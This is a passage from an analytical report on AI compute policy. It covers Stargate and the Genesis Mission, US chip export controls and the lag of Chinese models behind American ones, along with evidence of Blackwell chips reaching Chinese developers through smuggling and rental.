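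These sums can matter to a small company, but Hohhot's compute vouchers total only about $7 million a year, whereas OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than most western cities, which helps keep AI companies in the places the programme was supposed to relieve.

Since November 2025, data centres that use Chinese chips have also been able to get up to half of their electricity costs back. Beijing had restricted purchases of Nvidia chips, and the subsidy compensates data centres for using chips that need more power to do the same work. If electricity is 5 per cent of a centre's three-year cost, halving the bill saves 2.5 per cent of that cost. With less efficient chips, both the electricity bill and the saving are larger.

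Rented state capacity could be worth much more. Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest American technology companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones. Ma suggests, without direct evidence, that one reason may be that Chinese companies rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own, which would mean that the state has been paying for machines its leading developers use. Caijing's figures are consistent with this, since state operators and local governments together planned to spend nearly as much in 2024 as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. But Caijing also found that the state operators' and local governments' centres had the worst problems with idle chips, which is hard to explain if the biggest technology companies were renting them on a large scale. That may have changed as demand grew in 2025 and 2026. The operators' customer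 records would show how much these companies rent.

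## Stargate and the Genesis Mission

On 21 January 2025, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined Donald Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a privately funded plan to build data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI has since trained at least one frontier model at a Stargate site. Ten months after the announcement, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI on Department of Energy computers.

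OpenAI and government officials presented the two programmes as part of a contest. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and to help protect the national security of the United States and its allies. "China is a competitor," Trump said at the Stargate event, according to Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025). The Genesis order refers to "global technology dominance in the development of artificial intelligence", as quoted in Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025).

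### Who pays for Stargate

The Stargate partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. Trump claimed credit for organising the project but did not say what the government would do for it. The next day Elon Musk, who then held a post in Trump's administration, wrote that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was wrong.

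The money has since come through separate deals. In July 2025, Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI, a contract that Converge Digest, a trade publication, values at more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle owns the chips at most of the sites, and OpenAI uses them. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that Oracle raised about $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt in November 2026 to pay for this, then declared the contract fully funded. Oracle's shareholders and lenders therefore carry much of the risk that OpenAI's business will not grow fast enough to cover its payments. SoftBank's part is smaller. It will own the hardware at two sites. SoftBank and OpenAI also each put $500 million into SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building one of those sites, according to Oladimeji (2026), *SB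 Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center*.

### What the partners had built by late 2026

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) identified seven American sites in April 2026, all with work under way. The table updates that survey with data from Epoch AI's pages *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*. Power means IT power, which excludes cooling and other overheads.

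| Site | Chip owner | Operating in 2026 (month of estimate) | Planned H100-equivalents | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW (November) | 1.0 million | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | 0 (July) | 3.6 million | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | 0 (September) | 5.1 million | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | 0 (July) | 2.5 million | End of 2028 |
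| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | 0 (July) | 2.6 million | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | 0 (May) | 2.9 million | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | 0 (April) | Under 0.3 million | Unknown |

Abilene accounts for about an eighth of the planned power but only about 6 per cent of the planned computing power, because the later sites should get newer, more efficient chips. Epoch AI puts Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion, which is also about 6 per cent of $500 billion. The partners have spent more than that in total, because they are already paying for construction at the other sites.

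Even at Abilene, the 824-megawatt figure is an estimate, which assumes that the last two of the eight buildings would take as long to finish as an earlier one had. The last confirmed figure is 618 megawatts, from an Oracle earnings call on 10 September. On 20 November, Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete". Epoch AI has counted buildings as operating too early before. In April, it counted four, then cut the number to two after Oracle gave the working capacity as 200 megawatts.

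A week after Oracle gave that figure, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029. This capacity was almost entirely contracts and building sites, with about 2 per cent of it running at Abilene.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, the company building the Abilene campus, had the first two buildings operating 12 months after vertical construction began, the shortest time Cleanview has measured. Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still not online in June. During the first winter, the site lost days at a time to problems with power and cooling equipment. Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, also finds the approach expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put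 the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas power plants but not the chips, whereas an ordinary data-centre building costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt.

Amazon started building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time, and connected it to the grid. By Cleanview's measurements, the campus passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Abilene has since overtaken it in computing power, though not in electricity. In late November, Epoch AI put Abilene at 1.02 million H100-equivalents and New Carlisle at 818,000. Both were behind Colossus 2, Musk's newer site in Memphis, at 1.48 million.

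### Models trained at Abilene

OpenAI states that GPT-5.5, its model of April 2026, "was trained at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas". Developers rarely identify where a model was trained this clearly, though OpenAI does not say whether all the training took place there. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the claim about where it was trained comes from Oracle, which owns the chips and has an interest in showing investors that they are useful.

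Only the first two buildings were running before GPT-5.5 came out, with about 255,000 H100-equivalents between them. They were large enough for the job. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 in about two months:

255,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁰ FLOP per second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

The partners have therefore committed money, built machines, used them and made a frontier model on them. Whether GPT-5.5 came earlier as a result depends on what OpenAI would have done without the site. Abilene supplied about 15 per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had simply gone without it, while its total otherwise quadrupled every year, the loss would have set the company back by:

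365 × ln(1.74 ÷ 1.485) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 42 days

Six weeks is a high estimate of Abilene's contribution at that date, since OpenAI would have looked for other machines without it. The federal government's contribution can only be a fraction of Abilene's.

### What the federal government contributed

At the launch, Trump promised executive orders to make sure the new data centres would have enough energy, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025, he signed "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure". By then the first buildings at Abilene were nearly finished. Workers had begun clearing the land in May 2024. Crusoe applied to Texas for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas plant there about five months before the White House event. The state granted the permit, on which Abilene depended, in six days, while Joe Biden was president.

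Federal help is much more substantial at a newer project in Pike County, Ohio, on Department of Energy land at a former uranium enrichment plant. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reports that the plant was on a list of 16 federal sites where the department might invite companies to build data centres. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity there (OpenAI, 2026), more than all seven earlier sites are likely to provide together. SB Energy will own and run the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* reports that the first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028 and that construction should continue until 2032.

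Japan is to fund the Ohio site's 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, which is expected to cost $33.3 billion, under a trade and investment agreement with the United States, according to w.media's *U.S. DoE and DoC partner with SoftBank and AEP* (2026). In EnergyTech's *DOE Partners with Softbank and AEP Ohio*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the Japanese partnership "a direct result" of Trump's trade policies. Tariffs are central to those policies, so on his account they helped to finance a power station for OpenAI. SB Energy will also spend $4.2 billion on transmission lines. Baxtel, a data-centre directory, states that the American government will own the gas plant. If so, the Ohio project is partly state-owned, though the plant's cost is only about 7 per cent of the $500 billion that Baxtel gives as the upper estimate for the whole campus.

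Nvidia, a supplier, is providing the largest guarantee at the site. It is backing OpenAI's lease for the first 4.25 gigawatts and has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of any fall in the site's value if SB Energy has to sell it. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* points out that Nvidia would owe this money only if OpenAI failed to pay or became insolvent. The guarantee should therefore not be added to the investment total.

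In March 2026, Trump also called technology companies to the White House and asked them to build their own power supplies. Amazon, Google and others signed a pledge to pay for the electricity and equipment their data centres need, and the Department of Energy says the Ohio project follows it, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The political benefit of the pledge is that it protects households from higher bills, but it does not make building cheaper for the companies and may make it more expensive.

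### Capability before and after Stargate

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in about April 2024, nine months before Stargate's announcement and some 17 months before the first Abilene building opened. The pace has held roughly steady since, so the index provides no evidence that Stargate noticeably sped up frontier AI.

This comparison is too weak to exclude an effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the first model known to have come from the Abilene site, nearly two years after the land there was cleared. Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate uses data only up to 1 September 2026, little more than four months after that release. The effect would also be hard to see, because six weeks of progress at 14 points a year is 1.6 points, less than the gap between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's best models at the end of 2025.

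Stargate could also have contributed to progress without raising its rate. Frontier progress has depended on computing power growing several-fold a year, and the rate might have fallen without new sites like Abilene. But it would be equally wrong to credit Stargate with keeping the rate up, because OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024, before Stargate existed, and other companies were also expanding quickly.

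### What companies were spending anyway

At the promised pace, Stargate would cost $125 billion a year. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* estimates that the data centres developers started building in the United States in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. That money will be spent over several years, and the total includes Stargate's own sites, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, Stargate as announced is perhaps an eighth of the American boom. In November 2026, developers had 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly six times Stargate's original goal, and another 65 gigawatts already operating.

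Most of the money comes from companies that did not need a White House launch. Five American companies, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, own most of the world's AI computing power, and all but Oracle have been building for their own purposes. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the biggest single sites, finds that their computing power has doubled about every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024. The builders of the record-holding sites are mostly the big cloud companies and Musk's. Abilene fits the growth trend, and the 99 sites tracked by Epoch AI have a combined 19 times Abilene's power.

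If OpenAI had not taken the original Abilene campus, another company probably would have. OpenAI might then have had less computing power and a competitor more, with little change in the total. The evidence is what happened when OpenAI dropped a plan to expand there in March 2026. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site almost at once, and by October Crusoe had started a 450-megawatt building for Microsoft.

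### Whether power and permits were holding companies back

The best argument that Washington sped things up starts from the fact that companies could order chips and raise capital, but many could not get electricity. Cleanview reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven, that Ohio's largest utility stopped accepting requests for a time, and that the most efficient gas turbines took up to seven years to arrive. Ylli Bajraktari, who leads the Special Competitive Studies Project, which studies technological competition with China, told Defense One at the launch that a lack of infrastructure was America's biggest bottleneck in AI. A government may therefore achieve more by supplying land with room for a power plant, or by shortening the permit process by a year, than by supplying money.

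The Ohio campus is the strongest case for this. A private company would have struggled to assemble a site that large and $33.3 billion of foreign money for its power supply. But the campus will have no computers running until 2028, so it cannot have affected any model released so far.

At the other sites, states and towns have made more of the decisions than Washington has. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to the Doña Ana site in March 2026. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months that autumn, then allowed 620 gas engines with 2,582 megawatts of capacity at Shackelford. The town of Lordstown has banned further data centres. After the November elections, nine states with 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity had a governor or governor-elect who had promised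 or imposed a pause. The Indian Express's *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports that OpenAI's finance chief said the company would carry on building, and that it offered residents access to its construction plans. A federal permitting order cannot waive a state's air permit, but federal regulators do have a say over some projects, including the New Mexico pipeline, where environmental groups want them to slow the process.

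New Carlisle also counts against the argument, because it was the first campus to reach a gigawatt and it did so on the ordinary grid. It shows that a company with the right location did not need special help, but it does not show that enough such locations remained.

Dated records could settle much of this. The most useful would be application and approval dates for every permit and grid connection at large data centres before and after the July 2025 order, with the 16 federal sites compared with similar private ones. Delivery records would show whether computing was limited by a shortage of electricity or of chips. If chips sat in warehouses for lack of electricity, then faster power meant more computing, but if finished buildings lacked chips, help with power mostly changed where the chips went. OpenAI would also have to disclose which training runs it postponed for lack of machines, and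 what other capacity it could have rented.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is much more fully a government programme than Stargate. The executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025) established it on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). That would require growth of about 7 per cent a year, though there is no agreed way to measure productivity and impact. McKenzie (2025) reports for the American Institute of Physics that members of the administration have compared the programme in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. However, an executive order cannot appropriate money, which only Congress can do.

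The American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of computers, data and AI models, is at the centre of the plan. Darío Gil, the mission's director, calls it "a scientific instrument for the ages". *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, makes the energy secretary responsible for establishing and operating it. The platform is to draw on the state-owned supercomputers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The department must also gather scientific data for it, including open data, results of federally funded research and data that companies own. Converge Digest reports that researchers would use the computers and data to train *foundation models*, large models adaptable to many tasks, and to run AI agents that carry out parts of the research.

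The order prioritises advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors, according to Tech Policy Press. A model that predicts how a new alloy will behave could be very valuable in one of these fields even if it could not write a letter. It would not count as frontier AI in the sense that matters for the race narrative, or appear on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

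The department's existing machines are also small by the companies' standards. El Capitan, its fastest, was 22 per cent as fast as Colossus in March 2025, or equal to about 44,000 H100s. Abilene now has about 23 times as much computing power as El Capitan. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, El Capitan would need about 11 months to match the compute used to train Grok 4, a model from July 2025, and scientists could not use it for anything else during that time. The laboratories could therefore train a large general-purpose model, but they would finish far behind the companies.

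Genesis could still help frontier developers indirectly. Better chip designs or cheaper nuclear power would eventually give them more computing power, and the government's scientific data might improve their models if they were allowed to use it. Advances in chips and reactors take years to reach a working data centre, so any extra computing power would come well after the models companies are training now.

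## American limits on chip exports to China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. These export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on how computing power affects frontier AI, because US officials decided who would lose access, regardless of how well the developers were doing. Yet Chinese models have stayed about four to seven months behind the best American models. Either computing power matters less than many people claim, or Chinese developers have had more of it than US officials intended.

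The experiment has serious flaws. Epoch AI's capability scores start in January 2023, so they cannot show how large the gap was before the controls began. No comparable country kept full access to the chips. The rules also changed almost every year, sometimes in opposite directions.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, first restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections, which it could still sell in China. In October 2023, BIS restricted such chips too. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new test replaced connection speed with performance density, a chip's computing speed relative to its size. BIS also extended the licence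 requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale. It said it was targeting chips "critical for military advantage".

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a low rated speed but runs trained models well. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued two more rules in quick succession. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how companies that make and package chips should check their customers. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

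The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and lifted the restriction that summer. In return, Nvidia had to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. By then, Beijing was warning state-linked firms not to buy Nvidia's products. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero (Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*). Chinese companies could therefore buy some good Nvidia chips legally for most of the first three years of the export limits.

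### The H200 decision

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. He kept Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, off limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the reasoning was that selling China older American chips might slow its efforts to make its own without giving up the American lead.

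From January 2026, BIS reviewed export applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

Approvals under the policy could have nearly doubled the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, according to a House committee's count reported in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000.

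Far fewer H200 chips arrived. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 by November, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

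By 2026, the Chinese government was keeping chips from its own companies to help domestic chipmakers. That policy contributed to any shortage that year, so the shortage is a poor measure of what the American controls achieved.

### The rule on rented computing

Until November 2026, the controls covered chips but not their remote use. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

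The policy changed after Huang resigned on 12 November in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips Chinese firms use remotely. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict Megaspeed. He said Trump had made it "very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s" (The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). Taken literally, that would exclude the H200, whose sale Trump had approved. A week later, Bessent said sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, 2026).

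BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16 bits:

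989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s could repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3 in a little over four months, but would need more than 50 years to repeat the run for xAI's Grok 4. The threshold therefore allows small projects but rules out frontier training.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on their use. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule applies to chips already in place, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that it covers training a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

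### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the lag differ mainly because researchers define "catching up" differently. The table compares four results based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Comparison | Period | When a model counts as having caught up | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | Its score is no more than one point below the American record | 7 months |
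| Open-weight and all models | January 2023 to October 2025 | Not stated with the result | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | The older record is not significantly better | 4 months |
| The same models, stricter test | January to May 2026 | Its score is higher than the older record | 6 months |

For the first comparison, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score on each day and found the last date when the best American score was no higher. By this measure, Chinese models lagged by 4 to 14 months. No Chinese model led the index during the period.

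Edwards and Emberson compared open-weight and closed models in an Epoch AI study of May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the result is a good guide to China's position. They randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score each time. An open-weight model counted as level with an older record-holder if it beat that model in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This rule favours the open-weight models, and without it their lag grows from four months to six.

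The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The estimates of four, six and seven months could therefore all reflect the same gap. An earlier Epoch AI study put the open-weight gap at about 7 points, which is too close to 8 to show that the gap has widened.

Edwards and Emberson warn that the index may make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are, because makers of open-weight models seem to tune them more to public tests and American companies keep some of their best models unreleased.

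How Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, compares with the leading American models depends heavily on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week after the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of K3's skill at cyber-attacks, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises. One test used 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine. The best closed models gained full control of the program on an average of 20 of them, and K3 on none. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.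 K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times.

The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not see the same performance. K3's overall cyber score also came from a single benchmark. But the assessment was independent, and the gap it found on the hardest tasks was much larger than Moonshot's own results suggest.

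### Why months can mislead

The same lag in months represents a larger difference in capability when the frontier moves faster. Before April 2024, the highest score on the index rose 8.3 points a year, so a seven-month lag amounted to about 5 points. At the present rate, it amounts to about 8. The longest lag Epoch AI recorded, 14 months, ended when a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, after a period of slow improvement in American models.

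If five points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a model eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

Neither measure accounts for how many copies of a model a country can run. The five largest American owners had about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies at the end of 2025, so with equally good models they could have run about 14 times as many copies. *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that supports the controls, emphasises this point most. It argues that chips that now run chatbots will soon run large numbers of autonomous engineers and scientists. On that view, the controls could succeed even if the gap between the best models closed.

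### What Chinese developers say about compute

DeepSeek's technical report for its V3.2 model of December 2025 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with fewer FLOP, and proposes more pre-training compute to fix this. When BIS published the remote-access rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

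These companies have reasons to stress a shortage of compute. They can use it to excuse a disappointing model or to help persuade either government to allow more chips. But DeepSeek's statement is quite specific, and it fits estimates of training compute. Epoch AI puts V3.2 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly 16 times as much, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

DeepSeek is also the source of the best-known claim that compute hardly matters. Its technical report for V3 gave the cost of training as about $5.6 million, and many commentators took this for the cost of building a frontier competitor. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those hours can be checked against Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run:

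2.788 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed

3.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.9 × 10²⁴ ≈ 34%

That is a normal rate for a well-run cluster, so the figure is credible for the final run. But the technical report excludes earlier research and experiments, which usually cost much more than the final run, and it also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but the $5.6 million is a poor guide to the cost of reaching the point where such a run is possible.

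### Smuggled and rented chips

In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over nearly three years. In October 2026, a grand jury indicted the owner of a California server business over equipment worth more than $300 million that had allegedly taken a similar route. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that report their location, describes both cases and cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025.

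Estimates of the total vary widely. *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch, attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that about 2 million advanced chips were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of $1 billion a quarter, which would buy about 320,000 chips in two years even if each cost only $25,000. The larger figure comes through two news outlets, which may have dropped a qualification. Either amount would add substantially to the chips that Chinese companies are known to own.

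An American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's report on V4, unlike the one on V3, does not name the training chips. But few developers disclose their hardware, as Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) found in an audit of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform.

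In November 2026, the research group UnemploymentLabs published the first technical evidence. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a *seed*. The software divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so the pattern of numbers depends on how many cores the chip has. The main chips in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, have 132 cores, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training leaves a few of the original numbers almost unchanged, and the group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip type for ones that reproduced them.

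Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026). Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that, in a further test, a real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 sampled rows of numbers from one version of V4. An H100 could not reproduce them. No outside group had repeated the physical tests in full by mid-November.

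The match shows which chip generated the starting numbers, but not where that chip was. A developer could then have trained the model on other hardware, though this seems unlikely. The group does not claim that anyone broke the law, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, renting Blackwell chips abroad was apparently legal at the time.

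Rented capacity may have been as important as smuggling. The Wall Street Journal reported that a site in Malaysia held 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. If each is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site has the capacity of about 90,000 H100s, or 9 per cent of all the AI computing capacity Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Megaspeed has bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), but denies shipping any to China illegally.

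Because of these routes, national ownership figures understate the computing power leading Chinese developers could use. Stockpiles add to the problem. The latest models UnemploymentLabs tested from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai matched Hopper chips, but the match does not show whether those chips were H800s bought legally in 2023, smuggled H100s or licensed H200s.

### Chinese chips and borrowed methods

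Scarcity has pushed Chinese companies towards Chinese-made chips. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. AI Proem's *Part 1* repeats a claim from Chinese AI circles that this delayed the release by almost three months. If so, the switch accounts for much of a four-to-seven-month lag, although it may save time later. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on AI chips it developed itself.

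Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the controls drove Chinese laboratories to innovate and to adopt domestic chips, because they feared losing access to American ones. DeepSeek had a strong reason to save compute. But American developers wanted cheaper models too, and without the controls Chinese engineers might have found the same methods and had more chips to use them on.

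Chinese developers also learn from American papers and, American companies allege, by distilling American models. Both give them some of the benefit of American companies' compute. Chinese laboratories also publish much of their work, so one company's methods for saving compute soon spread to the others. A Chinese model's score therefore reflects more compute than its developer used, and the size of its gap with American models is weak evidence of how Chinese laboratories would do with no one ahead of them.

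### Two readings of the gap

Some observers take the small gap as proof that compute matters less than its advocates claim. A rough calculation from the 14-fold difference in computing power supports them. OpenAI's compute quadruples every year, so if capability depended on compute alone, a developer with a fourteenth as much would be this far behind:

ln 14 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.9 years

The measured lag is less than a third of that. Comparing individual models gives a similar result. In July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 145.8. GPT-5, released 13 days later, took roughly 14 times as much compute and scores 150.0. Based on how scores rise with training compute across the sizes of Llama 3.1, that much extra compute should have raised the score by 5 to 12 points, but GPT-5 scores only about 4 points higher.

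Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese developers borrowed both chips and methods, so the true shortfall was smaller than 14-fold and the Chinese results partly depended on American compute. They can also point out that China has never taken the lead, and that leading may require far more compute than following. On this view, the gap persists because of compute and will widen as AI systems do more of the research.

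Comparisons among Chinese models give mixed evidence on whether newer chips produce better models. Tests matched DeepSeek V4 to Blackwell chips and the latest Z.ai model tested to older Hopper chips, but the Council on Foreign Relations judged V4 only narrowly better than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Newer chips therefore gave DeepSeek no obvious advantage. Kimi K3, a much larger model also matched to Blackwell, was a noticeable jump over earlier Chinese models. UnemploymentLabs estimates that K3 and the larger V4 model were each trained on thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that some of the clusters cost $200 million to $300 million, though it has little confidence in its chip counts.

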